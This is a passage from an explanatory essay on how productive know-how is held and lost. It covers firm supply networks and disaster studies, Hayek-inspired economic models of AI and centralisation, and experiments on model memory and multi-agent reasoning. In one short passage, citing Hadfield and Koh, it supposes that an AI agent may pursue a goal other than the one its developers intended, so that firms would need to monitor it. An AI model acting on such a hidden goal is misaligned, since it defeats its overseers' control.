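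None of these studies measured an organisation that had stopped production. The shipyards were busy throughout, and Lockheed was still making aircraft. Using their rates of know-how loss to predict how much a closed yard would retain after a year assumes that know-how fades at the same rate when nobody uses it. It could fade much faster, because a closed yard's workers take other jobs and its managers sell the equipment.

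### What the records and machines leave out

Someone who acquired a factory along with its manuals, drawings and production data would be better placed than Moses Brown, who had a machine but nobody who could run it. They would be worse placed than the car plant's second shift, which had the machines, a week of demonstration and experienced people nearby. Much of the car plant's know-how was in settings and instructions that a newcomer could follow, so good records would help with routine production more than the theory of tacit knowledge suggests, though they would help less with faults that nobody had recorded.

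A newcomer would also lack practice in judging whether a result was good. Sauder and Williams judged a smelt partly by its sound and smell, and a temperature log would not have included either. Instruments could record some of these signals if someone knew they mattered. A newcomer would have to learn the rest through trial runs and pay for the ones that failed.

Hidalgo uses the Space Shuttle as an example of manuals not being enough, but the long wait for a replacement is weak evidence of how much knowledge was lost. The United States retired the shuttle in 2011 and relied on Russian capsules for nearly a decade to take its astronauts to the International Space Station while SpaceX and Boeing developed replacements. The companies were designing new spacecraft, not rebuilding the shuttle from its manuals. A 2019 audit found the work about two years behind schedule, so most of the wait was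 planned.

The last factory making Polaroid film, in the Netherlands, was about to close in 2008 when Florian Kaps, an Austrian who sold instant film online, took it over. He had the original machines and a small group of experienced staff, but his company still took years to make good colour film again. The staff could run the machines, but some of the know-how needed to make the film had always been outside the factory, and some of the chemicals they needed were no longer sold.

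## What supply disruptions show about networks of firms

Most manufacturers, like the Polaroid factory, depend on know-how held by other firms. When a supplier suddenly stops work, its customers find out whether anyone else can do the same job.

### The size of the network

Pichler, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, estimate that the world has more than 300 million firms, connected by about 13 billion supply links. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, explains that the number of links comes from multiplying 300 million firms by an average of about 40 domestic suppliers each, not from a direct count.

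*Firm-level production networks* (Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, 2026) also finds an average of around 40 links per firm, but puts the number of firms at about 200 million. That would give 8 billion links, not counting those between countries.

The average of 40 comes from the tax records of Ecuador and Hungary. In countries with value added tax, the tax office may record who sold to whom and how much tax they paid, so researchers can work out the value of each sale. Ecuador's records, and Hungary's most recent ones, include even the smallest sales. Bacilieri and colleagues found that some firms have very many customers, but no firm has a similarly large number of suppliers. One firm's know-how can therefore be in use at thousands of others.

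*Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2025) reports that about 55% of supply relationships disappear within a year. Many are probably casual purchases, such as hiring a caterer, where the customer can easily go elsewhere next time.

### Why some suppliers are hard to replace

A carmaker can buy standard bolts from many firms, but if a supplier has designed a gearbox for one car, a new supplier would have to design it again and make new tools. The carmaker would have to test the new gearbox and certify that it was safe. The old supplier's engineers may also have spent years working with the carmaker's engineers on faults that appeared only when the gearbox was in the car. Some of what they learned concerns how the two firms' products fit together, and a new supplier would have to learn this too. An AI system that could design the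 gearbox would save some of this time, but the new supplier would still have to make the tools and the carmaker would still have to run the tests.

A shortage of car chips in late 2025 showed that replacing lost supply can be slow even when the know-how is common. The Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, and China responded by stopping exports of finished chips from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Daily Sabah reports that these chips are used in parts ranging from brakes to electric windows and cost a fraction of a penny each. Nissan and Honda cut production because they didn't have enough of them.

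Such a chip passes through three tiers of suppliers before it reaches a Volkswagen. Volkswagen does not buy from Nexperia, according to Space Daily, but some of its parts suppliers use Nexperia's chips, so the first tier is a parts maker such as Bosch. The second is the Dongguan plant, which assembles and tests the chips. The third is the European side of Nexperia, which sends Dongguan the silicon wafers, according to Tom's Hardware.

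A carmaker may not know about the second and third tiers of its supply chain. Pichler and colleagues note that firms can observe only their direct suppliers and customers. During the shortage, Nissan's chief performance officer, Guillaume Cartier, told reporters that "we do not have full visibility". Autofile reports that he could assess supply at Nissan's direct suppliers but found it harder further down the chain.

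Nexperia's chips were standard parts, and S&P Global (2025) says that other qualified suppliers made equivalents that would fit without a major redesign. But a car often contains hundreds of these chips, and manufacturers had to requalify the replacements and check that they were safe. Just Auto reports that some customers instead bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and supplied them to Nexperia in China for packaging. Toyota was better prepared because it tells its suppliers to stockpile several months' worth of chips, according to The Jerusalem Post.

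### Disasters that hit some suppliers and not others

Natural disasters allow a more systematic test, because they disrupt some suppliers and not others for reasons unrelated to their customers. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 major disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, including hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. American listed firms have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could see who supplied whom. They counted a supplier as hit if a disaster struck the county where it had its headquarters, and excluded customers within 300 miles of their supplier.

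When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, from an average of about 10%. Yet these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every $1 that the suppliers lost. Firms that bought from the supplier at other times, but not when the disaster struck, showed no such fall. This makes it unlikely that the disasters simply reduced demand for the customers' products.

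Barrot and Sauvagnat then separated suppliers whose products were likely to be hard to replace, which they call specific, from the rest. They did this in three ways:

| Sign that a supplier is specific | Fall in customers' sales growth, specific supplier hit | Fall, other supplier hit |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry's goods are mostly not standard commodities | 4.3 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends a lot on research relative to sales | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
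| It has many recent patents | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |

The disasters reduced specific suppliers' sales no more than other suppliers' sales, but the specific suppliers' customers suffered more, which suggests that few other firms could step in. The reason may not be a lack of know-how, since a patent can stop a competitor that knows how to make the part. In a summary for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat say they would expect similar results if a disaster hit a customer's own division that made a specific part. If so, moving production inside the firm would not remove the risk, however large its firmbyte.

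Buying from several places seems to reduce the harm from supply disruptions. Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022), in *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks*, studied American disasters up to 2017 and found that when a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 30% on average. That is 30% of the growth rate, not 30 percentage points, so it is close to Barrot and Sauvagnat's result. The effect was weaker for firms that bought from many suppliers or many regions.

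The American data cover only direct customers. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) followed the damage from the March 2011 earthquake in north-eastern Japan beyond direct customers. They used a credit agency's records of about 750,000 firms, about 21,000 of them in the disaster area. They sorted firms elsewhere in Japan by how many supply links separated them from that area, and compared them with firms at least five links away.

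In the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among direct customers of firms in the disaster area, and 3.1 points lower among their direct suppliers. Growth was 2.8 points lower among the customers' customers, and 2.1 points lower even among firms four links downstream. The groups had grown at similar rates the year before the disaster. When Carvalho and colleagues repeated the analysis with randomly drawn supply links, the effect almost disappeared.

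Firms in western Japan showed a similar pattern even though they kept their electricity, which suggests that power cuts alone don't explain it. The earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident shut down several power stations, but the west's grid runs at a different frequency from the east's and can exchange little power with it, so the power cuts didn't spread there.

Carvalho and colleagues use a model of the economy to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points, although the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of national output. They estimate that the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

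### How few firms carry most of the risk

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records to simulate the failure of each of 91,595 Hungarian firms in turn. In the model, a manufacturer that loses half of an essential input loses half of its output. Rubber is essential to a tyre maker, for example, but consultants are not, because it can manage without them for a while. When a firm fails, its customers deliver less to their own customers and its suppliers lose orders. The simulation follows these effects from firm to firm until they stop spreading.

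The failure of any one of 32 Hungarian firms, 0.035% of the total, would affect about 23% of national output. For 99.8% of firms, the figure is less than 1%. The losses from the 32 mostly overlap, because about two thirds of them depend on one another so closely that the failure of any one would stop the rest, and the others supply this core. Some of the 32 are large and some small, so a firm's size did not indicate whether it was one of them.

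The 23% figure depends heavily on which inputs the model treats as essential. If every input is essential, the most dangerous firms each affect about 42% of output, and if none is, the group of 32 disappears. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in a model of the American economy. A firm's size was a rough guide to its risk when firms could replace one input with another, but some small firms carried far more risk than their size suggested when inputs could not be replaced.

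In practice, Japanese firms fell between these extremes. Carvalho and colleagues estimated from firms' sales that companies could partly replace one supplier's goods with another's over a year. The Hungarian figures are therefore more believable for the first weeks after a failure than for the following year.

In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) applied the same kind of model to Ecuador and found 64 firms that could each stop more than 80% of production by failing. In a real economy, other firms would probably find some way around such a failure. The results for pairs of firms are more useful. The worst pair they found would stop 94% of production if both firms failed, even though the losses from each firm failing separately add up to only 0.36%. Customers can turn to one firm if the other fails, but they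 have no alternative supplier if both fail.

Among two million pairs of firms chosen at random, only 0.14% caused more than four times as much damage when both failed as the sum of their separate losses. But a second firm with the same know-how offers little protection if one flood can stop both.

Tax records usually show how much a firm paid but not which products it bought. The models therefore assume that firms in the same industry make the same product, and that a firm with a small share of its industry's sales is easy to replace. The failure of a small company that was the only maker of a particular valve would look harmless if many other companies made valves, so the count of 32 could miss the firms whose know-how is rarest.

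Zelbi and colleagues swapped suppliers within industries in six parts of the Ecuadorian and Hungarian networks, keeping each firm's production roughly the same. This reduced average risk by 16% to 50%, but the result depends on the same assumption. Real firms could probably achieve less, since two suppliers in one industry may make quite different things.

### What the speed of recovery says

A flood can ruin machines and stock, cut off power and keep staff at home. Barrot and Sauvagnat could not tell which of these had stopped the suppliers they studied. In most cases the workers survived and still knew how to do their jobs, so customers lost access to know-how that still existed.

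Recovery was fairly quick. American suppliers' sales growth was lower for about three quarters after a disaster. Their customers' growth was weakest after three to four quarters and then recovered, though they did not make up the sales they had missed. In the four worst-hit Japanese prefectures, industrial production fell by more than 40% at first, but a year later it was only about 3.5% below its level before the earthquake.

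A year is too short for newcomers to learn a difficult trade, so most of the know-how must have survived. It could have survived in damaged firms that repaired their plants, or in competitors that took over their orders. Only the second would show that several firms shared the know-how, but total output would look much the same either way. Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new supply links, so some probably switched partners. But their data do not show whether the new partners made the same parts.

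Disasters damaged specific and other suppliers about equally, so the gap between their customers' losses is better evidence than the speed of recovery. Customers of the other suppliers lost little, presumably because they could buy the same thing elsewhere or had enough in stock. Customers of specific suppliers more often had to wait.

A supplier that closed for good would provide a harder test, because its customers could not wait for it to reopen.

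## Economic models of AI and divided knowledge

### Knowledge of time and place

Firms replace suppliers all the time, usually without a disaster that draws attention to the change. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that goods keep flowing only because people constantly make small adjustments of this kind, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". He was replying to economists such as Oskar Lange, who thought a planning board could direct an economy if it had enough information. Much of the economics of AI and divided know-how starts from his argument.

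Hayek accepted that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But production also depends on what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is idle, a colleague has an unused skill, or a warehouse has spare stock. A shipper can earn a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Textbooks don't contain such facts, and many are no longer useful after a week.

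A central authority would struggle to collect these facts, because it has to work from summaries. Hayek pointed out that statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, even though those differences may matter. A report that lists 500 tonnes of steel sheet in a region may leave out that most of it is cut off by a flooded river. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

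The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek thought prices made up for this. Suppose a tin mine closes. The few buyers who know about it look for tin elsewhere, the price rises, and a canning company that has never heard of the mine uses less tin or switches to another material. The price of that material then rises too, and its users cut back. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know the cause.

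Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices. It could not trace every consequence of every small change, so it would have to give each scarce resource a number for its importance and work from that. An AI system that ran a whole economy would therefore probably use prices of a sort, even if nobody sold anything. Its main difficulty, on Hayek's account, would be getting the data.

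Tin is an easy case for prices because one tonne is much like another, but a carmaker can't learn from a price who else could make a gearbox designed for one of its cars. During the chip shortage of 2025, Nissan needed to know which of its suppliers' suppliers were running out of chips, and it couldn't get that from prices. Where inputs are specific, firms have to share some knowledge directly as well as trade.

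### Who should own the cafés

Hayek wrote that the relevant facts could never all be "given" to one mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* what would change if AI could collect much of this local knowledge.

In one of their examples, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether a café chain's headquarters or its two local managers should own the cafés. Each café needs premises and ovens, which anyone can own, and knowledge of the neighbourhood, which at first only its manager has. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything. Headquarters can't promise a payment for each thing a manager might learn about local tastes, so her effort depends on what she expects to get when the parties divide the proceeds.

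The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each party receives the average of what its arrival adds when the three arrive in a random order. Half the time, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. One time in six, she finds headquarters there but not the other manager. One time in three, both are already there, and who owns the cafés makes no difference.

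The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary value that she could get by working alone. Suppose a little more effort is worth £60 when she works with headquarters on her own café, and α is 0.2, so that it would be worth £12 if she worked alone. Her expected reward for the effort, leaving out the part that ownership doesn't affect, is then:

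| | Manager owns her café | Headquarters owns both cafés but lacks the managers' knowledge | Headquarters owns both cafés and has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| With headquarters only (one time in six) | £10 | £10 | £10 × λ |
| Alone (half the time) | £6 | £0 | £0 |
| Total | £16 | £10 | £10 × λ |

If managers cannot pass on what they know, they should own the cafés. This raises a manager's reward from £10 to £16 and leaves headquarters' incentives unchanged, because headquarters can't run the second café without the other manager and so gains nothing from owning it. But if AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can coordinate the two cafés, and central ownership gives even the manager a stronger incentive once λ is above 1.6. The general threshold is 1 + 3α. If a manager could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

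Central ownership can also be better below the threshold. At a λ of 1.5, it reduces the manager's reward from £16 to £15 but gives headquarters more reason to invest, and headquarters' extra effort might make up for the manager's lost effort.

Headquarters must also be able to use everything it knows, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to many cafés and let headquarters coordinate only some of them. With 100 identical cafés and the same α, central ownership is guaranteed to be better when λ is above about 1.2 if headquarters can coordinate all 100. If it can coordinate only 25, the guarantee requires a λ above 4.8. They expect AI to raise the number of cafés that headquarters can coordinate.

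Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These changes fit the model, but most came before modern AI, and large chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give no estimates of λ or α, so their model is a better guide to the direction of AI's effect than to its size.

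Economists disagree about whether AI will centralize or decentralize control. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while its manual already sets out many of the local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. In the model, this would raise α. If a manager could get half the value of her effort by working alone, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also flow outwards from headquarters, but they think central control will still prevail where coordination matters a lot.

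Goldfarb also mentions platforms such as Shopify, which provide small sellers with payments and logistics but leave the business decisions to them. The model leaves out this arrangement, since its cafés get the full benefit of coordination only under one owner. Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of billion-dollar companies with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat it as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. It could be both, since one person would control a great deal of output but far more people could start such a company.

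### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A chain's sales records may show that a café has never sold peppermint ice cream, but they can't show whether that is because nobody wants it or because the café has never stocked it. Somebody has to try selling it there to find out.

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) called competition a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. In his view, competition shows which goods are scarce and even which things are goods, whereas economists usually start with a list of scarce goods. He thought much of people's useful knowledge was an ability to notice opportunities. They could not list this knowledge for a government office, and they can use it only when they see from prices what others want.

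Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that markets create knowledge as well as collect it, so a machine that collected everything people know today still could not replace them. He distinguishes information, which already exists and which AI is good at gathering, from knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular situation. He concludes that AI makes central planning no more workable for a country or a firm. Firms can plan, he says, only because markets outside them provide prices.

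Davidson's argument works well against a system that only reads past data, but it is weaker against AI agents that act. An agent that rents a stall, sets a price and sees who buys learns something nobody knew before, much as a human stallholder does. But the agent may lack competitors with different ideas. In a market, thousands of people act on their own hunches, most of which turn out to be wrong. A central planner could also run experiments, but only those it thought worth running, and copies of one model may all produce the same guesses.

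Evidence can't easily settle how much this matters. Hayek conceded that nobody can check how well competition works in the cases where it is useful, because it is useful only when observers don't already know all the facts, and then they can't tell how many it missed. He relied instead on the history of societies that used competition more than others, but that history covers only human planners.

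Acemoglu (2023) agrees that Hayek's case is about creating information as well as using it, but he also objects that a planner with perfect data may still have terrible aims. About five million people died in the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, and Acemoglu says that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could. He also doubts that markets will stay decentralised if a large share of humanity gets its information from the same AI model.

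A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute blog observed that arguments against a fully planned economy do not rule out one that is far more centralised than today's. That seems right. Goldfarb also has reservations about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm. The café chain buys its flour at a market price, and an AI collective that made toasters could buy its copper the same way. It would have to do without human markets only if it had no human firms to trade with, and even then its members could trade with one another.

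### How a team can beat a better machine

In the café model, AI helps someone run a business but does not staff it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models firms that can consist of people, AI agents or both. It separates competence, how well the members do their tasks, from coordination, how well they work together as the firm grows.

In Imas and colleagues' main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. A coder has skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the firm's average skills in the two tasks, which stays low if either one is low. A coder working alone scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer. But a firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each task, so it scores 5. They call this mosaic intelligence.

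Suppose an AI model has a skill of 3 in both tasks. It beats every coder and every writer in a test of individuals. But a thousand copies of it still average 3 in each task, so together they score 3, which is less than the human team. Customers might still choose the copies if they were cheap enough.

This advantage comes from combining different strengths and doesn't depend on the members being human. A firm could reach 5 by running one AI model excellent at coding alongside another excellent at writing. Imas and colleagues allow only one kind of AI at a time, so their results probably understate what a varied AI collective could do.

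A larger firm can divide work more finely, but each member then has more colleagues to deal with. In the example, output per member in a firm of m members is:

competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

Here y is the members' average coordination skill. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off just below 5.8. The last factor is the drag from having more colleagues. It keeps shrinking as the firm grows, provided that y is below 1. Output per member is therefore highest at one particular size:

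best size = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Coders and writers have a y of 0.75, so the best team size is six. A coder produces 3.6 units alone and 5.0 in a team of six coders, while each member of a team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8. If y rose to 0.97, the best size would be about 57. As y approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1, each extra member makes the others more productive, whatever the team's size.

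In Imas and colleagues' model, coordination uses up a share of whatever the members produce, so making every member more competent would raise output without making a larger firm worthwhile. In Becker and Murphy's model, coordination uses up a fixed amount of output for each extra member, so greater competence does make a larger firm worthwhile. Which assumption is closer to the truth matters a good deal for AI, whose task skills have improved faster than its teamwork.

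The example also includes two coordinators, who score only 1 in each task but have a y of 0.97. Adding one of them to a team of six lowers the average skill in each task from 5 to about 4.4 but raises total output from about 83 to 91. The firm would therefore be right to hire her, even though a test of individuals would rank her last.

### What happens as the AI improves

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent as many AI copies as they like, at a cost of 1 each. The economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, and people leave production if they would earn less than 0.25. Firms can sell to a large market, which takes any quantity at a fixed price, or to a niche market where demand runs out. The outcome depends on which of the AI's abilities improves:

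| Ability of the AI | AI firms | People |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination | About seven copies each | All 14 keep working, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordination | About seven copies each | Specialists move to the niche market, and coordinators work with AI and earn more than they do (0.48 against 0.39) |
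| Coordination above 1, but task skills no better than the best people's | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists keep working, but some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Better than everyone at both tasks and at coordination, which is above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists work in the niche market, and coordinators lose their jobs |

Specialists keep working in the last case because they accept low enough pay to be worth hiring. Imas and colleagues say this describes AI that has only just passed the threshold, and they don't consider what happens to jobs if it improves further.

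Better coordination can also let an AI overtake a more skilled human team. In another version of the example, people leave production if they would earn less than 1, which is also what an AI copy costs. The AI has a skill of 4 in both tasks, below the human team's 5. All twelve specialists have jobs when the AI's coordination is 0.80, but they all lose them at once when it reaches about 0.85. At that point, the formula puts the best size for an AI firm at about 11 copies, each producing about 13.7 units, almost exactly as much as each member of the human team. When Imas and colleagues instead held coordination at 0.96 and raised the AI's task skills from 3 to 3.3, a mixed firm replaced its specialists a few at a time.

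Testing only single agents would give no warning of the sudden change, so Imas and colleagues want benchmarks that measure how output grows as more copies work together. In experiments so far, the coordination skill of AI teams has been well below 1. Imas and colleagues think this will make firms smaller at first, and they cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar ones. These start-ups may differ in other ways too, but their smaller size is consistent with the model.

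Imas and colleagues call these results scenarios rather than forecasts, and they admit that their formula is a little "ad hoc". They chose the 1.75 for illustration, so the best sizes of seven and 57 are not estimates for real firms. They also assume that the price of compute stays the same however much a firm rents, but a giant AI firm might push up the price of chips and electricity. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent one firm from taking over in practice.

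A larger omission, for the question of productive know-how, is that firms in the model need only skills. Producers in the Scrabble model can also need a mine or a port, which better coordination skills could not replace. The model applies best to work such as software, where firms mostly need skills and computers.

### Copies and the personbyte

AI agents might coordinate better than people because they lack some human limitations. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the obstacles to unlimited growth in human firms seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly and can't put everything they know into words. Most dislike work, so employers have to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle train them not to shirk. A firm could copy one agent's improvement to all the others, and it might enter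 many industries if skills from one carried over to the next.

Some of this depends on unsolved problems. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers can't be sure what goal an agent has learned to pursue. An agent that never shirks may still pursue the wrong goal, so a firm would have to monitor for that instead.

Their point about communication is more convincing. Hadfield and Koh describe the inner workings of neural networks as still largely mysterious, so an AI model's skill can be as hard to write down as a craftsman's. But copying the model's file also copies the skill, without an apprenticeship.

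The personbyte, the largest amount of productive know-how one person can hold, needs some adjustment to apply to AI. An AI model is limited by what it learned in training and by how much it can take in during a single job. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the second limit at between several hundred and a couple of thousand pages for models available in 2025. Running more copies of a model doesn't raise either limit for any one copy.

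Suppose a factory has 100,000 pages of drawings, logs and repair notes, and a model can take in 2,000 pages at a time. Fifty copies could cover all of it between them. The copies would start out identical, but after reading different pages, each would hold information that the others lacked. This is Hayek's problem of divided knowledge on a small scale. A copy looking into a fault in the paint shop might need a fact from a page that another copy had read, and neither would have enough information to tell. Searching the files would help only if the copy could work out what to search for.

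Practice also makes copies differ. If 100 copies each spend a month learning to run a different machine, the group will have far more know-how than any one of them. But the firm can't combine that know-how by copying files, because giving the lathe copy the welding copy's file would replace what the lathe copy had learned. Developers would have to train one model on the records of all 100, or the copies would have to leave notes for one another. Training on all the records might not preserve every skill, but if it worked, every copy could have the result immediately. If 100 people had each spent a year learning a different trade, they would need another 99 years to learn the rest at the same rate.

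If all 100 copies spent the month on the same machine instead, they would mostly learn the same lessons, and the firm would gain little besides the extra hours of work.

When the copies pool what they learn, they tend to make the same mistakes because they know the same things. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could happen across a whole economy if many firms use copies of one agent. They cite as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. In a supply network, one flood would not hit two factories on different continents, but if the same model runs both, one error could stop them on the same day.

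An AI collective would therefore have to balance the advantages of identical members against those of different ones. Imas and colleagues expect copies to coordinate well because they are identical, share a goal and can hand over their work without losing anything. The human team in their example scored 5 instead of 1.8 because its members were different. A collective of identical copies would give up that gain, along with the varied hunches that Hayek thought competition needed. A collective of many different models would keep the gain and the hunches, but its members would have some of the trouble people have understanding one another. None of these models shows where the best balance lies.

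### When juniors stop learning

AI may also affect how people renew their know-how, which they do largely by having juniors work beside experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Novices accept low pay for routine work because they learn by watching the experts they meet. Each novice also has an idea of their own, and ends up with the better of that idea and the best skill they observed.

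If machines do the routine work, fewer novices meet experts. Today's experts gain because the work costs less, but the next generation knows less than it otherwise would have. Ide finds that a competitive market automates too much entry-level work. Novices can't afford to pay for their training, so employers don't have to consider what the novices would have learned. In the worst case, tacit knowledge gradually disappears and growth stops.

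Ide gives a formula for the effect on long-run growth. The annual growth rate of output per person falls by this many percentage points:

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

In this formula, g is the growth rate before automation (2%), a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65%). T is the length of each career stage (20 years), and θ, which Ide sets at 0.5, measures how much experts differ in skill. If machines take over 30% of entry-level tasks, the term in round brackets that contains a is about 0.873. Raising it to the power 0.025 gives 0.9966, so annual growth falls by about 0.35 percentage points. If machines take over 5%, it falls by about 0.05 points.

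These small reductions in growth compound. In the 30% case, Ide assumes that AI also raises output once by 7%. Slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years and leaves output in 2100 about 14% lower than it would have been without AI. In the 5% case, a one-time gain of 0.71% disappears within 15 years, and output in 2100 is 2.7% lower.

Ide says this estimate is neither a forecast nor a formal calibration. It leaves out any new ideas that AI might produce, which could easily outweigh a loss of 0.35 points. It also assumes that every entry-level task teaches something, although Ide acknowledges that some are too menial for that. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Ide cites a study that found that employment of young workers fell by about 13% in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or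 grew.

AI could also replace some of the missing lessons. Ide considers AI co-pilots, which give experts advice that they would otherwise need years of experience to work out. Co-pilots help people who learned too little as novices, but they also give novices less reason to learn, so in the model they make up for only part of the loss.

How much this matters for production depends on whether AI can acquire the experts' know-how. If it can, people could forget how to do a job without output falling, although they would then depend on the AI. The risk is greatest in trades where AI takes over the juniors' work long before it can do the experts' work. A firm in such a trade could look more productive for 20 years, until its experts retired and nobody had learned to replace them.

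## Experiments on groups of AI agents

The economic models do not specify how much know-how an AI model can store or how well a group of agents can combine what its members know. Researchers have tried to measure both, mostly with memory tests, puzzles, and programming and mathematics problems.

### How much a model can store

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) measured how much each parameter can hold by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorizing them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

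At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could memorize 450 gigabytes, or 150 million pages of plain text at 3,000 bytes per page. Someone who read 100 pages a day for 60 years would read about two million. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities had only 6.9 million parameters, so a trillion is nearly 150,000 times larger than any model in that table. The rate also depends on what the model memorizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels, which would reduce the total to about 98 gigabytes, or 33 million pages.

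A model without know-how could recite a memorized treatise on smelting and still be unable to explain why a batch of iron shattered. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than the models could memorize, they began to learn general patterns instead of individual passages. A model that has learned to add, for example, can do a sum it has never seen. Learning general patterns is closer to know-how than memorizing is, and the figure of 3.6 bits does not include it.

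*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) finds that better training methods have packed skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not obscure facts, which a model has to store because it can't work them out. On standard tests, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 could match one with 70 billion from 2023. Yet even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations. The quirks of one factory's machines are more obscure than that, so a model would usually have to look them up or learn them while working there.

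Extra copies of a model add nothing to the 450 gigabytes, and whatever the copies learn separately, they have to tell one another.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks since the 1980s to test how well groups of people combine what their members know. The facts that every member knows point to the wrong answer. Each member also has information that nobody else has, and the group can find the right answer only by putting these pieces together. The members don't know that their information differs.

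*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned these tasks into HiddenBench, a test for AI agents. In one task, four agents must decide where to send people during a flood. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks worse because its school has little privacy and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails, though there is also a driveway.

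Each agent then has one more fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. No single fact rules out a destination. Together they mean that the bridge is about to flood and fire is blocking the way to the tunnel, so everyone should go to North Hill.

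Li and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier on 65 such tasks. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts reached 98.1%. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. This selection guaranteed a gap before discussion, but it doesn't explain why discussion closed so little of the gap.

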